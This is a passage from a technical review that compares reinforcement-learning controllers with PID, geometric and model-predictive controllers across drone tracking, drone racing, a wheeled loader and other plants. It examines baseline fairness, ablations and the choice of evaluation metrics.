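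Some of the survey's entries also seem harsh when compared with the original papers. Huang and colleagues tuned their baseline's gains by hand on the real drone, using both the smooth and the sharp-cornered paths, so in some sense the baseline was tuned on the scored task. Molchanov and colleagues describe their baseline as tuned mainly for trajectory tracking, with closely spaced points that each specify the full state. They reported no tracking advantage for RL, and on the smallest drone the average error was 0.11 m for the baseline and 0.19 m for the network. The network's advantage was in recovering after someone threw the drone into the air, which it did in 80% of throws on that drone.

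One of the three RL papers without a geometric baseline did include a strong classical one, an MPC. In *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022) trained networks on more than 600 trajectories and gave them the next ten reference states. On a real racing trajectory, the MPC's average error was 20 cm and the best type of network's was 53 cm. The MPC also had lower error on the other six test trajectories, though by less than a centimetre on two of them. The evidence that RL had already overtaken classical control in drone tracking was always weaker than Kunapuli and colleagues imply when they call that view accepted wisdom.

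### An even protocol

Kunapuli and colleagues removed all three asymmetries. They simulated an ordinary quadrotor and one with a rigid arm, where the task was to control the arm's tip. The main test was to follow Lissajous curves, paths such as figures of eight in which each coordinate is a sine wave with its own size and frequency. A simpler test was to reach a fixed point from up to 2 m away along each axis and hover there.

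Both controllers maximised the same reward:

r = 15·exp(−d/δ) − 4·(heading error) − 0.05·(velocity error) − 0.01·(angular velocity error)

Here d is the distance from the target and δ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. A perfect run averages a reward of 15. RL training ran for 200 million simulated steps, took about half an hour, and adjusted roughly 276,000 weights, including the critic's. The geometric controller has twelve gains, but the team used the same values for the two horizontal axes, so Bayesian optimisation chose only eight.

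Both controllers also received the next ten waypoints of the path. The network took them as extra inputs, and the geometric controller used the differences between waypoints to estimate the derivatives it needed. The team then ran each controller on 1,000 trials with randomly drawn paths and starting errors.

### What each asymmetry is worth

The team also built deliberately weakened versions of the geometric controller. The table gives the results for these versions with the arm attached. In the same setup, the full RL controller had a position error of 0.118 m and a reward of 13.62. Position errors are root-mean-square values averaged over the trials. The last column shows the reduction in error that a paper could have reported for RL if it had used each weakened version as its baseline.

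| Geometric controller | Position error (m) | Reward | Apparent reduction by RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised on the scored curves, with feedforward | 0.136 | 13.79 | 13% |
| Optimised for hovering instead | 0.153 | 13.70 | 23% |
| Tuned by hand | 0.167 | 13.49 | 29% |
| No feedforward | 0.318 | 11.94 | 63% |
| Integral term in place of feedforward | 0.350 | 11.52 | 66% |

The view of the path ahead affects tracking error far more than the objective or the practice tasks. Without feedforward, the geometric controller's error more than doubles. The network depends on the upcoming waypoints even more, and its error rises to 0.406 m without them. If neither controller had seen the path ahead, the geometric one would have tracked better. Tuning the geometric controller by hand adds only 0.03 m of error, but that is enough to put the network ahead on reward. Tuning it for hovering adds less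 error and leaves it ahead on reward. These smaller increases depend on the particular tuner and tasks, and a less skilled tuner could have added much more error.

Kunapuli and colleagues report that an integral term did worse than no feedforward at all (last row), and suggest that the automatic tuning was sensitive to the integral gains. The worked example above gives one reason why an integral might not help on a moving path. But a PID controller with its integral gain set to zero is identical to one without an integral, so a thorough search should never give the version with an integral a clearly lower score. In the hovering test that version scored 9.96, against 13.76 without the integral, so the search must have missed or excluded very small integral gains. The result is therefore weak evidence against integral action, and tests on real drones suggest that it helps. When Molchanov and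 colleagues set the integral gains of their baseline to zero, its tracking error on the smallest drone rose from 0.11 m to 0.20 m. A real drone's battery voltage sags and its motors are slightly mismatched, which produces steady errors that the basic simulation lacked.

### The best versions compared

With every handicap removed, the two controllers were close:

| Vehicle | Controller | Reward (maximum 15) | Position error (m) | Heading error (rad) |
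|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | RL | 14.20 | 0.119 | 0.274 |
| Quadrotor | Geometric | 13.45 | 0.158 | 0.483 |
| Quadrotor with arm | RL | 13.62 | 0.118 | 0.487 |
| Quadrotor with arm | Geometric | 13.79 | 0.136 | 0.405 |

From these figures, Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that the geometric controller "outperforms RL on the reward objective", while RL has only a slight advantage in position error. The reward claim is true only for the vehicle with an arm, where the geometric controller leads by 0.17 points out of 15. On the ordinary quadrotor, RL's reward is 0.75 points higher, and the geometric controller falls almost twice as far short of a perfect score as RL does. In the abstract of the published conference version, they go further and describe geometric control as "on par or better than RL in most practical settings". The summary on the project website for *Leveling the Playing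 Field*, that there is no clear winner, is more accurate.

The better argument for the geometric controller comes from plots of error against time. Its median error falls to zero, whereas the RL controller gets near the path sooner but then stays slightly off it. Root-mean-square error combines the approach to the path with the error that remains afterwards, so long trials favour the geometric controller and short ones favour RL. On the quadrotor, the geometric controller's standard deviation across trials was 0.20 m, larger than its mean error of 0.158 m, while RL's standard deviation was 0.05 m. A minority of bad runs therefore probably accounts for much of the gap in mean error. In a safety-critical task, those runs might matter more than RL's steady offset.

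A ball-catching test shows what the quick start is worth. The drone had to bring the tip of its arm to a falling ball in time:

| Time available (s) | RL | RL observing only the centre of mass | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 65% | 72% | 30% |
| 1.09 | 100% | 75% | 37% |
| 1.53 | 100% | 85% | 49% |
| 1.99 | 99% | 94% | 97% |

Observing the tip of the arm directly does not explain the main network's advantage over the geometric controller, which works from the drone's centre of mass. A network limited to the centre of mass (middle column) still caught far more of the faster balls than the geometric controller did. The team suspects that the geometric controller's nested structure is responsible. Its fixed gains may also contribute, because they have to suit both a long dash and the last few centimetres, while a network can react differently in each. However, all three controllers used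 settings optimised for hovering, so the comparison is even but does not show each controller at its best. The geometric controller might have caught more than 30% with gains tuned to catch balls in 0.79 seconds.

### When the model is wrong

The team then tested the controllers on simulated drones that differed from the one used for tuning. In one experiment, they randomly varied each drone's mass, inertia and thrust-to-weight ratio within a 20% range. Some of the controllers had been trained or tuned while these same quantities varied, a method called domain randomisation.

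RL performed better than the geometric controller. When trained with 20% randomisation, it scored a reward of 13.56 with a position error of 0.119 m, the same error as on the unaltered quadrotor. When tuned under the same randomisation, the geometric controller scored 12.16, well below its earlier 13.45. RL trained without randomisation still scored 13.35. The project website for *Leveling the Playing Field* describes the geometric controller as the more robust of the two in this comparison, which contradicts the paper's figures and text.

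The geometric controller's lack of an integral term may explain part of its loss. With Kp at 6, a drone 10% heavier than the controller assumes will settle about 16 cm too low. An engineer who expected uncertain payloads would add an integral term or estimate the mass in flight. The controller that was best when the drone's parameters were known exactly was therefore not the best classical choice for this experiment.

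Another experiment favoured the geometric controller. The team tuned both controllers on simplified dynamics, in which the motors respond instantly, and tested them on a simulation with motor lag and limits on motor speed. RL's reward fell to 2.9, with a position error of 0.86 m, while the geometric controller kept a reward of 12.7. The network had learned to switch its commands rapidly between extremes, which real motors cannot follow. Training it on the realistic dynamics fixed this and gave the highest reward, 13.1. So RL needed a simulator that included motor lag, which made little difference to the geometric controller. On a new plant, engineers may not know which effects their simulator leaves out.

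All of these results come from simulation. The nearest hardware evidence is from Eschmann and colleagues, who flew a 27-gram drone around a figure of eight at three speeds:

| Time per lap (s) | PID error (m) | Geometric error (m) | RL error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 5.5 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

As in the simulations, geometric control was slightly better in slow flight and RL was better in fast flight. The choice of baseline matters even more than the speed. At 5.5 seconds per lap, RL reduced the error by 76% relative to PID but was marginally worse than the geometric controller. A comparison with PID alone would have shown a fourfold improvement, but not that a classical method from 2011 achieves the same.

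### When matching the two sides hides a real advantage

Giving both controllers the same objective shows which one optimises it better. But it can hide a benefit of RL, that the designer can choose an objective classical methods cannot handle. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of better optimisation from the effect of a different objective in drone racing, where the aim is to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible.

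Song and colleagues first had RL and MPC follow the same precomputed time-optimal trajectory, with the same cost function. MPC followed it more closely in both a simple simulator and a more realistic one. They then used the same RL algorithm to train a network to make progress towards the next gate, with no trajectory to follow. In the realistic simulator, the trajectory-following network failed, while the gate-progress network passed every gate. Standard MPC cannot use the gate-progress objective directly because that objective is too irregular for the solvers. They conclude that RL won because of its better objective rather than because it was better at optimisation.

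If both controllers had strictly needed the same objective, the study would have ended after the first experiment, with MPC ahead. But the second comparison should also use the classical controller in its best form. In the real-world tests, the trajectory-following MPC crashed at launch every time because its reference trajectory required full thrust, leaving none for corrections. Earlier researchers had avoided this by planning with less thrust, and completed every lap in 6.12 seconds. Another MPC design, tuned at the track by an expert, averaged 5.8 seconds. The network averaged 5.35 seconds and succeeded in 85% of its runs. Its times were therefore about 8% to 13% shorter than those of classical controllers that people would really fly. That difference is substantial in racing, but much smaller than the comparison with the crashing MPC suggests.

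The same difficulty arises with the view of the path ahead. Ten waypoints in the study by Kunapuli and colleagues cover at most 0.2 seconds of flight. That suits a geometric controller, which uses only the derivatives of the path at the present moment. On a smooth Lissajous curve those derivatives also say a good deal about what comes next. On a zigzag they give no warning of the next corner, and a controller that can take in a longer stretch of path has a real advantage. Huang and colleagues varied the length of this preview on simulated zigzags:

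| Preview given to the network (s) | Tracking error (m) |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | failed |
| 0.3 | 0.240 |
| 0.6 | 0.055 |
| 0.9 | 0.073 |
| 1.2 | 0.101 |

Giving both controllers the same 0.2 or 0.3 seconds of preview would have seemed fair but would have severely impaired the network. On the real drone, with 0.6 seconds of preview, the network tracked zigzags with an error of 0.083 m, while the classical baseline with PID position control crashed on all ten zigzags. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that lower gains might have prevented the crashes but would have made tracking on smooth paths much worse. An engineer would more likely have kept two sets of gains, or had a planner round off the corners before the controller received the path. The MPC in the same study had 0.8 seconds of preview and an error of 0.183 m, so preview alone does not explain the network's lead.

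Comparisons are better based on what the real plant can supply than on strict equality between controllers. If operators know a reactor's power demand half an hour ahead, as in the study by Beja-Battais and colleagues, every controller should receive that information in whatever form suits its design. If an insulin pump has no information about a meal until the wearer announces it, no controller should receive the meal schedule in simulation. Each controller's designers can then choose their own training or tuning objective, provided the final score measures the task itself, such as lap times and crashes, or hours spent outside the safe glucose range. A matched experiment like the one by Kunapuli and colleagues is still needed, because only that experiment can show whether an advantage comes from the learned controller or from the objective, practice and information its designers gave it.

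## Tracing an advantage to sensors, actuators or the network

A neural controller usually differs from its PID baseline in several ways. It may read more sensors, move more actuators, compute a different kind of function and maximise a different objective, and the final scores show only the combined effect. Researchers can separate these effects with an ablation, in which they remove one difference, keep the others, and measure how much of the performance gap disappears.

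One ablation is often not enough to show whether an advantage comes from the network or its sensors. Suppose a PID controller with three sensors has an error of 10, and a network with eight sensors has an error of 4. If the network's error rises to 10 without the five extra sensors, the network is no better than the PID controller when both use three sensors. But a classical controller with all eight sensors might also have reached 4, in which case the network was not needed. Two types of controller and two sets of sensors give four combinations, and testing only two or three of them can lead to the wrong conclusion about the cause.

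### Sensors: a drone that balances a ball

Liu and Huang (2025), in *Rich State Observations Empower Reinforcement Learning to Surpass PID*, removed the extra sensors from a network that had beaten PID. In their simulation, one end of a beam is hinged at a fixed height and the other hangs from a drone by a cable. The drone raises and lowers its end to roll a ball to a target. The controller under test chooses a change in the drone's vertical speed 60 times a second, and a separate flight controller carries out each change. A run succeeds if the ball is within 1 cm of the target after 10 seconds.

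The PID controller received the ball's position error and the first and second differences of that error. The network also received the ball's speed, the beam's angle and angular velocity, the drone's vertical speed and its own previous command. The PID loop oscillated whatever gains Liu and Huang tried by hand. They found that limiting the drone's vertical speed reduced the oscillation, so they tuned the gains again for each of three limits. They then trained new networks on PID's three inputs. The success rates over 1,000 runs were:

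| Limit on vertical speed | PID, three inputs | RL, three inputs | RL, eight inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 100% | 90% | not tested |
| 0.3 m/s | 61% | 36% | not tested |
| 0.5 m/s | 14% | 7% | not tested |
| none | oscillated | 2% | 100% |

Under the tightest limit, PID succeeded as often as the eight-input network, but it took 2.6 seconds to settle instead of 1.7, and its commands kept oscillating.

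Liu and Huang considered whether RL's advantage came from better-chosen parameters, a nonlinear function, or more information. The network did worse than PID when both had the same inputs, so they rejected the first two explanations and attributed the advantage to the extra information.

The nonlinear explanation was rejected too quickly. PID's command here is a weighted sum of the three inputs, which a network with two layers of 256 neurons can approximate closely. If the network still succeeded less often than PID, training had failed to find a good function that the network could represent, so the result does not show how well the best nonlinear function of three inputs could perform. A nonlinear function might also help only when all eight inputs are available. The experiments still need a run with a classical controller that receives the full state.

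A rough calculation suggests how that run would have gone. The command changes the drone's speed, the speed changes the beam's tilt, the tilt changes the ball's speed, and the ball's speed changes its position. If friction is ignored and the physical constants are absorbed into the gains, small motions of the PID loop grow or decay as exp(st), where s solves

s⁴ + Kd·s² + Kp·s + Ki = 0.

The four solutions add up to minus the coefficient of s³, which is zero here, so they cannot all have negative real parts. No choice of gains makes every motion die away, which fits the oscillation that Liu and Huang could not remove by tuning. A network without memory has the same problem, because near the target any smooth function of these three inputs behaves like a weighted sum of them. Feeding back the drone's vertical speed, a measurement the flight controller already needs, supplies the missing s³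 term, and suitable gains then stabilise the loop.

Liu and Huang are therefore probably right that information made the difference. But a linear controller with one more measurement could probably balance the ball too, and nobody has shown how its settling time would compare with the network's 1.7 seconds.

### Actuators: two controls that PID never moved

Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did run the classical controller that Liu and Huang left out, though for actuators instead of sensors. They used the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated process designed for testing RL. The controller has to move an output from 50 to 70 and hold it there while keeping energy consumption and mechanical wear low. It has three controls, each ranging from −1 to 1. "Velocity" drives the output, "Gain" mainly affects consumption and "Shift" mainly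 affects wear. The reward at each step is

r = −((setpoint − output)/10)² − 0.005·consumption − 0.005·wear,

so a total closer to zero is better.

The PID baseline, with its derivative gain set to zero, moved only Velocity and left Gain and Shift at 0, while the RL agents moved all three controls. The best agent held Gain at −1 and Shift at +1, so Gu and colleagues fixed the baseline's Gain and Shift at those values, repeated their 100-point grid search for the PID gains, and ran the baseline again.

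| Controller | Gain and Shift | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0 and 0 | −291.56 |
| Best RL agent | free to move | −204.92 |
| PID, retuned | −1 and +1 | −203.46 |

A paper with only the first two rows could have reported that RL cut the total cost by 30%. In the third row, two constants and a retuned PID controller achieve the same reduction. The retuned controller's lead of 1.46 points means little, since the agent's score comes from a single episode of 200 steps.

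Gu and colleagues changed the constants and the PID gains together, so their result does not separate the effects of the two changes. They were still right to retune the gains, because the Gain control alters how strongly the process responds.

Gu and colleagues conclude that RL is most useful for discovering "non-obvious" settings that a simpler controller can then use. A plain search would have found these settings, because both are constants at the ends of their ranges. Trying −1, 0 and +1 for each control, with 100 pairs of PID gains for each combination, takes 900 episodes, or 180,000 simulated steps. Gu and colleagues trained 50 agents with the winning algorithm for 35,000 steps each, 1.75 million in total. RL would have more to offer on a plant with dozens of such settings, or one where the best settings change with the load, but a test with one setpoint change cannot show that benefit.

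The results of the 50 training runs also varied widely. With two of the three RL algorithms, including the one that produced the best agent, some runs solved the task and the rest got stuck on a bad policy. One failed agent drove the output to 100 instead of 70. The score of −204.92 comes from the best of the 50 runs. The retuned PID controller needs no training runs, so it avoids the risk of a failed one.

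Two controllers can also differ in how they command the same actuator. If a controller outputs a change in force, the software acts as an integrator by adding that change to the previous force. A controller that outputs the force itself has to do its own integration. In Char and Schneider's task with a single mass on a spring, the networks and the PID controller commanded the force differently, so the gap between their scores of 100 and 0 combines the effect of this difference with any benefit of the network. Running the PID controller through the network's interface would separate the two effects.

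### Structure: a network that is exactly a PID controller

If both sides have the same sensors and actuators, they can still differ in the function that turns measurements into commands. Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, show that a very small network computes exactly the PID function. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries a memory from one time step to the next. The memory holds two numbers, the accumulated error I and the previous error, and the command is a weighted sum:

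uₜ = c₀·eₜ + c₁·Iₜ₋₁ + c₂·eₜ₋₁

with c₀ = Kp + Ki·Δ + Kd/Δ, c₁ = Ki and c₂ = −Kd/Δ, where Δ is the time between samples. Every choice of the three weights corresponds to one set of PID gains and vice versa. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues ran the network and a textbook PID controller on eight classical plants, including an inverted pendulum and a pair of coupled tanks, and the two agreed to within rounding error. The result is old control theory, as they acknowledge. But it means that "neural networks beat PID" cannot be true of networks in general, and that a useful claim has to say what the parts beyond PID contribute.

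Their simplest example adds one term, proportional to the squared error. The plant is

yₜ₊₁ = 2yₜ − yₜ₋₁ + uₜ + 0.2·eₜ²,

where the last term always pushes the same way and outgrows any linear feedback when the error is large. They chose the PID gains, and then the gains plus the new coefficient, to minimise a cost computed one step ahead. The new term cancels just over half of the plant's squared term. It lowers the one-step cost by 5.88%, and no controller of any kind could lower it further.

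The effect on stability is larger. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues started each controller from 100,000 random states and counted how many runs diverged within 200 steps:

| Controller | Runs that diverged | Average cost of the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| PID, gains optimal one step ahead | 0.52% | 0.034 |
| The same PID plus a squared-error term | 0% | 0.018 |
| Linear-quadratic regulator | 0.033% | 0.015 |

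The last row shows that most of the improvement does not require the squared term. A linear-quadratic regulator is a linear controller whose gains minimise the cost over an unlimited future. On this plant it multiplies the error, its integral and its latest change by 0.558, 0.130 and 0.831, so it is a PID controller with different gains. Better gains alone removed about 94% of the divergences and gave the lowest average cost. The squared term prevented the rest, about 33 runs in 100,000, which could matter a great deal in a safety-critical task. Even with the squared term, the loop diverges from an initial error of −7. The example also favours the squared term, because the researchers chose a plant whose nonlinearity has exactly that form.

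In a harder test, they added a recurrent network with eight neurons to a PID controller whose tuning had used at least 650 times as many simulated episodes as one training run. The network's output started at zero, so training began from the tuned PID controller. On new plants from three simulated families, two of oscillators and one with a saturating input, the combined controller lowered the cost by 3.5%, 3.5% and 1.9%. Training had also adjusted the PID gains, so they trained the PID part alone from the same starting point, with the same budget and episodes. This reproduced 30%, 22% and 87% of the improvement. The network therefore accounted for most of the improvement on the oscillators but little of it on the plants with a saturating input. They added this ablation after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

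When training started from arbitrary PID gains instead, the trained controller was 3.7% better than the heavily tuned PID on the first family, but 14.0% and 3.0% worse on the other two. Once sensors, actuators and tuning are accounted for, the network itself contributed at most a few per cent in this study.

### Why learned controllers settle slightly off target

Networks without an integral state often leave a steady error, such as the small offset under RL in the drone study by Kunapuli and colleagues. An unmeasured load is one cause, as it is for a proportional controller. Training under varied loads does not solve this, because a network that receives only the present error always gives the same command at zero error, and that command can only be a compromise between the loads.

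Steady errors also occur without load. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Adviser-Actor-Critic*, attribute them to approximation errors in the network and to poor training samples. The reward often makes this worse. If it penalises squared error, the penalty for a 1% error is a ten-thousandth of the penalty for a 100% error, so removing the last small error barely improves the reward.

Giving the network a memory may not give it lasting integral action. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent design, each neuron's output lies between −1 and 1, so the command is bounded, whereas the integral of a constant error grows without limit. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues point out that this bound hardly matters on a real plant, where the actuator has limits too. Whether the network learns to accumulate error at all matters more. They trained LSTMs specifically to output the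 running integral. The typical error on a normalised scale was 2% to 7% over sequences of up to 128 steps, but about 90% over 2,048 steps, far longer than any training sequence. A controller trained on short episodes could therefore appear to have integral action in tests of the same length and lose it in continuous service.

One remedy is to calculate the integral outside the network and supply it as an input, as Char and Schneider did. Chen and colleagues warn that this can cause overshoot and oscillation. They propose shifting the target instead. They train the network as usual, then place a PID controller, which they call the adviser, in front of it. The adviser replaces the true error e with

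ε = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt,

and the network acts on ε. With Kp = 1 and the other gains at zero, nothing changes. With some integral gain, a robot arm that always stops 2 mm short receives a target that keeps moving away until the arm reaches the real one. The argument is the same as for the integral term in an ordinary PID loop.

Chen and colleagues derive stability conditions by treating the network and plant together as a second-order linear system in each direction. The gains must satisfy Kd > 0, Ki > 0 and Kp·Kd > Ki, where Kp and Kd include the system's own coefficients. The real combination is nonlinear, so these conditions can guide tuning but don't guarantee stability. The shifted target must also stay within the range of targets used to train the network.

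If a learned controller combined with an integral term has a lower final error than a baseline without integral action, the integral term is probably the reason, so the baseline should have one too.

### The objective: drone racing since 2023

The drone-racing study by Song and colleagues is the best-known attempt to find out why RL beat classical control, and Liu and Huang modelled their ablation on it. Song and colleagues concluded that RL won because its objective, progress towards the next gate, was better than following a planned trajectory, not because it was better at optimisation. They trained the networks for both objectives without domain randomisation, so randomisation cannot explain the difference between the two.

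Their simulated races show that the benefit was reliability more than speed. On the same simple drone model that the designers had used, but with a delay and random changes to thrust and drag, the results over 50 starting positions were:

| Controller | Average lap (s) | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| MPC following a time-optimal trajectory | 4.92 | 44% |
| Contouring control | 5.03 | 76% |
| RL, gate progress | 5.14 | 100% |

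Contouring control is a form of MPC that maximises progress along a path while penalising distance from it, without fixing when the drone must reach each point.

One combination was missing, a model-based controller with the gate-progress objective, which is too irregular for standard MPC solvers. Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, filled the gap with a sampling-based form of MPC called model predictive path integral control (MPPI). At each step, the controller makes thousands of random changes to its current plan, simulates each version, and averages them with weights that strongly favour those with the lowest cost. The method needs no derivatives, so the objective can be as irregular as the designer likes. Zhao and colleagues compared objectives and solvers with the same drone model:

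| Objective and solver | Circle (s) | Figure of eight (s) | Split-S (s) | Real circular track (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contouring, gradient-based | 7.65 | 12.03 | 17.10 | 5.84 |
| Contouring, MPPI | 7.14 | 10.26 | 17.43 | 7.13 |
| Gate progress, MPPI | 7.47 | 11.16 | 17.16 | 6.56 |
| Planned time-optimal flight | 7.29 | 10.72 | 16.52 | 6.33 |

The gate-progress objective works without RL but is not clearly better than contouring. With MPPI as the solver, it was slower than contouring on two of the three simulated tracks, but faster on the third and in real flight. The solver mattered at least as much as the objective. On the real drone, whose small computer could handle only a quarter as many samples, contouring with a gradient-based solver was the fastest.

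However, flight times alone may overstate how well contouring performs. *Perception-Aware Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight* (2026) notes that no controller, including RL, can beat a planned optimum if both use the same model. Contouring beat the planned time in three cases, so those flights must have departed from the planner's assumptions, perhaps by passing farther from the gate centres. Zhao and colleagues report that gate progress passed closer to the gates in real flight.

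Krinner, Romero and colleagues improved contouring control itself in *MPCC++* (2024). Three of them came from the laboratory behind the 2023 study, which two of the three had co-written. They replaced a penalty for straying from the gates with a hard constraint that keeps the drone inside a tunnel, which narrows at each gate. They also added a correction learned from real flights to the drone model, and used Bayesian optimisation to choose the controller's settings by lap time. The last change matters most for Song and colleagues' argument, because it tunes a classical controller directly on the goal of the race. Krinner and colleagues report that lap times were similar to those of the best RL policy and that every run succeeded, both in simulation and on the real drone. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) also describes contouring methods as more consistent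 than RL over repeated real flights, at comparable lap times.

Not everyone accepts that the gap has closed. *Race to Recovery* (2026), on recovering control of cars at the limit of grip, still ranks RL as the strongest demonstrated approach to that problem, ahead of MPC and expert humans. Its main examples are a policy that set superhuman lap times in the driving simulator Gran Turismo and a drone that beat champion pilots, and both came before the improved contouring controller. The Gran Turismo policy was rewarded for progress along the centreline and penalised for hitting walls, which the paper describes as the contouring objective "optimized directly rather than through a planner". On that account, RL's advantage in the car came from how it optimised the objective, whereas Song and colleagues had traced the drone's advantage to the objective itself.

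## What to measure besides tracking error

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025) report that most evaluations of deep RL for control judge controllers by eye or by tracking error. But a controller with low tracking error may still wear out its actuator or briefly push the plant past a safety limit. In *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design*, Sarhadi (2025) proposes eleven criteria for testing any controller as a black box. Six measure tracking, three the command and two robustness.

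### The eleven criteria

The definitions below assume a step test, in which the setpoint r jumps at time 0 and the test ends at time T. The output is y. As before, e is the error and u is the command.

| Criterion | Definition | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rise time | time until y first reaches the new setpoint | how fast the plant responds |
| Overshoot | highest y beyond the setpoint, as a percentage of the step | how far it goes past the target |
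| Settling time | time after which y stays within 2% (or 5%) of its final value | how long until the response is over |
| Steady error | r − y at the end of the test | what the controller never corrects |
| Integrated squared error (ISE) | ∫e² dt | total error, dominated by large errors |
| Time-weighted absolute error (ITAE) | ∫t·\|e\| dt | total error, dominated by late errors |
| Control effort | ∫\|u\| dt | roughly, energy or fuel used |
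| Command variation | ∫\|du/dt\| dt | how far the command travels in total, a proxy for wear |
| Peak command | largest \|u\| | whether the actuator can deliver it |
| Gain margin | extra loop gain before instability | tolerance of a more responsive plant |
| Delay margin | extra delay before instability | tolerance of slow sensors or computers |

Sarhadi defines rise time as the time from 0 to 100% of the final value, while Agyei and colleagues use the time from 10% to 90%. If an output approaches its setpoint exponentially with a time constant of 1 second, the 10–90% time is 2.2 seconds, and the output never quite reaches 100%. Three of the four controllers in Sarhadi's first test have identical rise and settling times, so Sarhadi seems to have measured rise time to 98%, which would take 3.9 seconds in this example. The integrals also grow with the size of the step and the length of the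 test, so ISE values from different papers can't be compared unless the tests match.

### How the winner depends on the metric and the length of the test

Suppose two controllers respond to a step of one unit with these errors:

A: e = 0.9·exp(−t) + 0.1

B: e = exp(−t/2)

Controller A responds quickly but stops 10% short of the setpoint, as a network without integral action might. Controller B has twice the time constant but removes the error completely, as a PI controller would. The table gives A's score, then B's, then the winner. Lower scores are better.

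| Measure | 5 s test | 10 s test | 20 s test | 60 s test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.6 / 1.0 (A) | 0.7 / 1.0 (A) | 0.8 / 1.0 (A) | 1.2 / 1.0 (B) |
| Absolute error | 1.4 / 1.8 (A) | 1.9 / 2.0 (A) | 2.9 / 2.0 (B) | 6.9 / 2.0 (B) |
| Time-weighted absolute error | 2.1 / 2.9 (A) | 5.9 / 3.8 (B) | 20.9 / 4.0 (B) | 180.9 / 4.0 (B) |

B overtakes A after about 7 seconds on time-weighted error and 11 seconds on absolute error, but only after 41 seconds on squared error, which gives little weight to small offsets. A team that trains and tests on squared error in 20-second episodes will therefore prefer A, even if the controller is meant for a plant that holds one setpoint for an eight-hour shift and needs B.

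A simulated test may miss the offset. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) describes a network that had learned to remove steady offsets in simulation but left one in real flight. The researchers tried adding integrators, reshaping the reward and training with disturbances, but none of these eliminated it. Estimating the offset and adding it to the reference worked.

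Sarhadi's own simulations show similar reversals. The task was to turn an underwater vehicle to a new heading with its rudder. One controller was a network trained with DDPG, an early actor-critic algorithm. For a small turn, the three fastest controllers scored as follows:

| Controller | Squared error | Time-weighted error | Command variation | Peak rudder command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional-derivative (PD) | 4.75 | 5.76 | 60 | 6.0° |
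| MPC | 5.78 | 5.60 | 23 | 2.3° |
| RL (DDPG) | 4.29 | 10.08 | 371 | 20.0° |

The RL controller had a lower squared error than the PD controller, but it overshot by 17% and its rudder command moved six times as much.

Sarhadi then tested a 20° turn and added rudder limits, unmodelled dynamics, a disturbance and sensor noise. The PD controller became unstable. With anti-windup added, it had the lowest squared error of the five controllers that stayed stable, and the RL controller had the highest. But the command from the PD controller with anti-windup varied more than 900 times as much as that of an MPC designed with the limits in mind. Sarhadi suggests that filtering would reduce this. The best controller in these results differs for almost every measure.

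### A wheeled loader with three PID tunings

Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, showed the trade-off between error and command variation on a real 23-tonne machine. Their RL agent, a recurrent network, controls the loader's speed by setting the gear direction, engine speed and brake. They trained it in a simulator learned from recordings of the machine, then installed it on the loader without further training. The reward penalised both speed error and abrupt or back-and-forth engine commands, which can damage the transmission.

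The agent and three PID controllers each drove the same production cycle:

| Controller | RMS speed error (m/s) | Mean absolute error (m/s) | 95th-percentile error (m/s) | Command variation (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL agent | 0.511 | 0.289 | 1.367 | 0.111 |
| PID 1, tuned for smooth commands | 0.709 | 0.512 | 1.447 | 0.035 |
| PID 2, Ziegler–Nichols on the machine | 0.569 | 0.300 | 1.433 | 0.258 |
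| PID 3, tuned for tracking in the simulator | 0.592 | 0.374 | 1.439 | 0.710 |

The RL agent had the lowest error on all three measures, but its RMS error was only 10% lower than PID 2's and its mean absolute error only 4% lower. With one set of figures per controller, the 4% difference could be chance. The agent's advantage over PID 2 was clearer in command variation, which was 57% lower, though its command still varied about three times as much as PID 1's. The agent did little to reduce the largest errors. The four controllers' 95th percentile errors were within 6% of each other, perhaps because all of them track poorly when the heavy machine changes direction.

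Roullier and colleagues conclude that only the RL agent is both accurate and relatively smooth, and the figures support this for the four controllers tested. However, PID 1 was tuned for smoothness and PID 3 for tracking, while only the agent was trained on a mixture of the two. Testing a PID controller tuned on the agent's reward would have been useful. Linear interpolation between PID 1 and PID 2 gives an RMS error of about 0.66 m/s for a controller as smooth as the agent. Real trade-off curves usually bend below such a line, but this one would have to bend far below it to match the agent's error of 0.511 m/s.

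RL looks much better in a second test on the loader, where the commanded speed swung between 2 m/s forwards and 2 m/s in reverse every 12.6 seconds. The agent's RMS error was 0.91 m/s and a PID controller's was 2.35 m/s. The PID controller lagged by 3.8 seconds, so it was often driving the wrong way, and it did worse than a parked loader, which would have had an error of 1.41 m/s. Beating a controller that performs this badly is not evidence against PID, and Roullier and colleagues do not state which tuning they used here.

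Sometimes only the command measures distinguish two controllers. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports using RL to hold the vertical position of the plasma in a real fusion device. In seven representative discharges, the RL controller's mean error was typically 1 to 5 mm, comparable to that of the PID controller in service, but it consistently used less coil effort.

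### Four RL algorithms scored by engineering criteria

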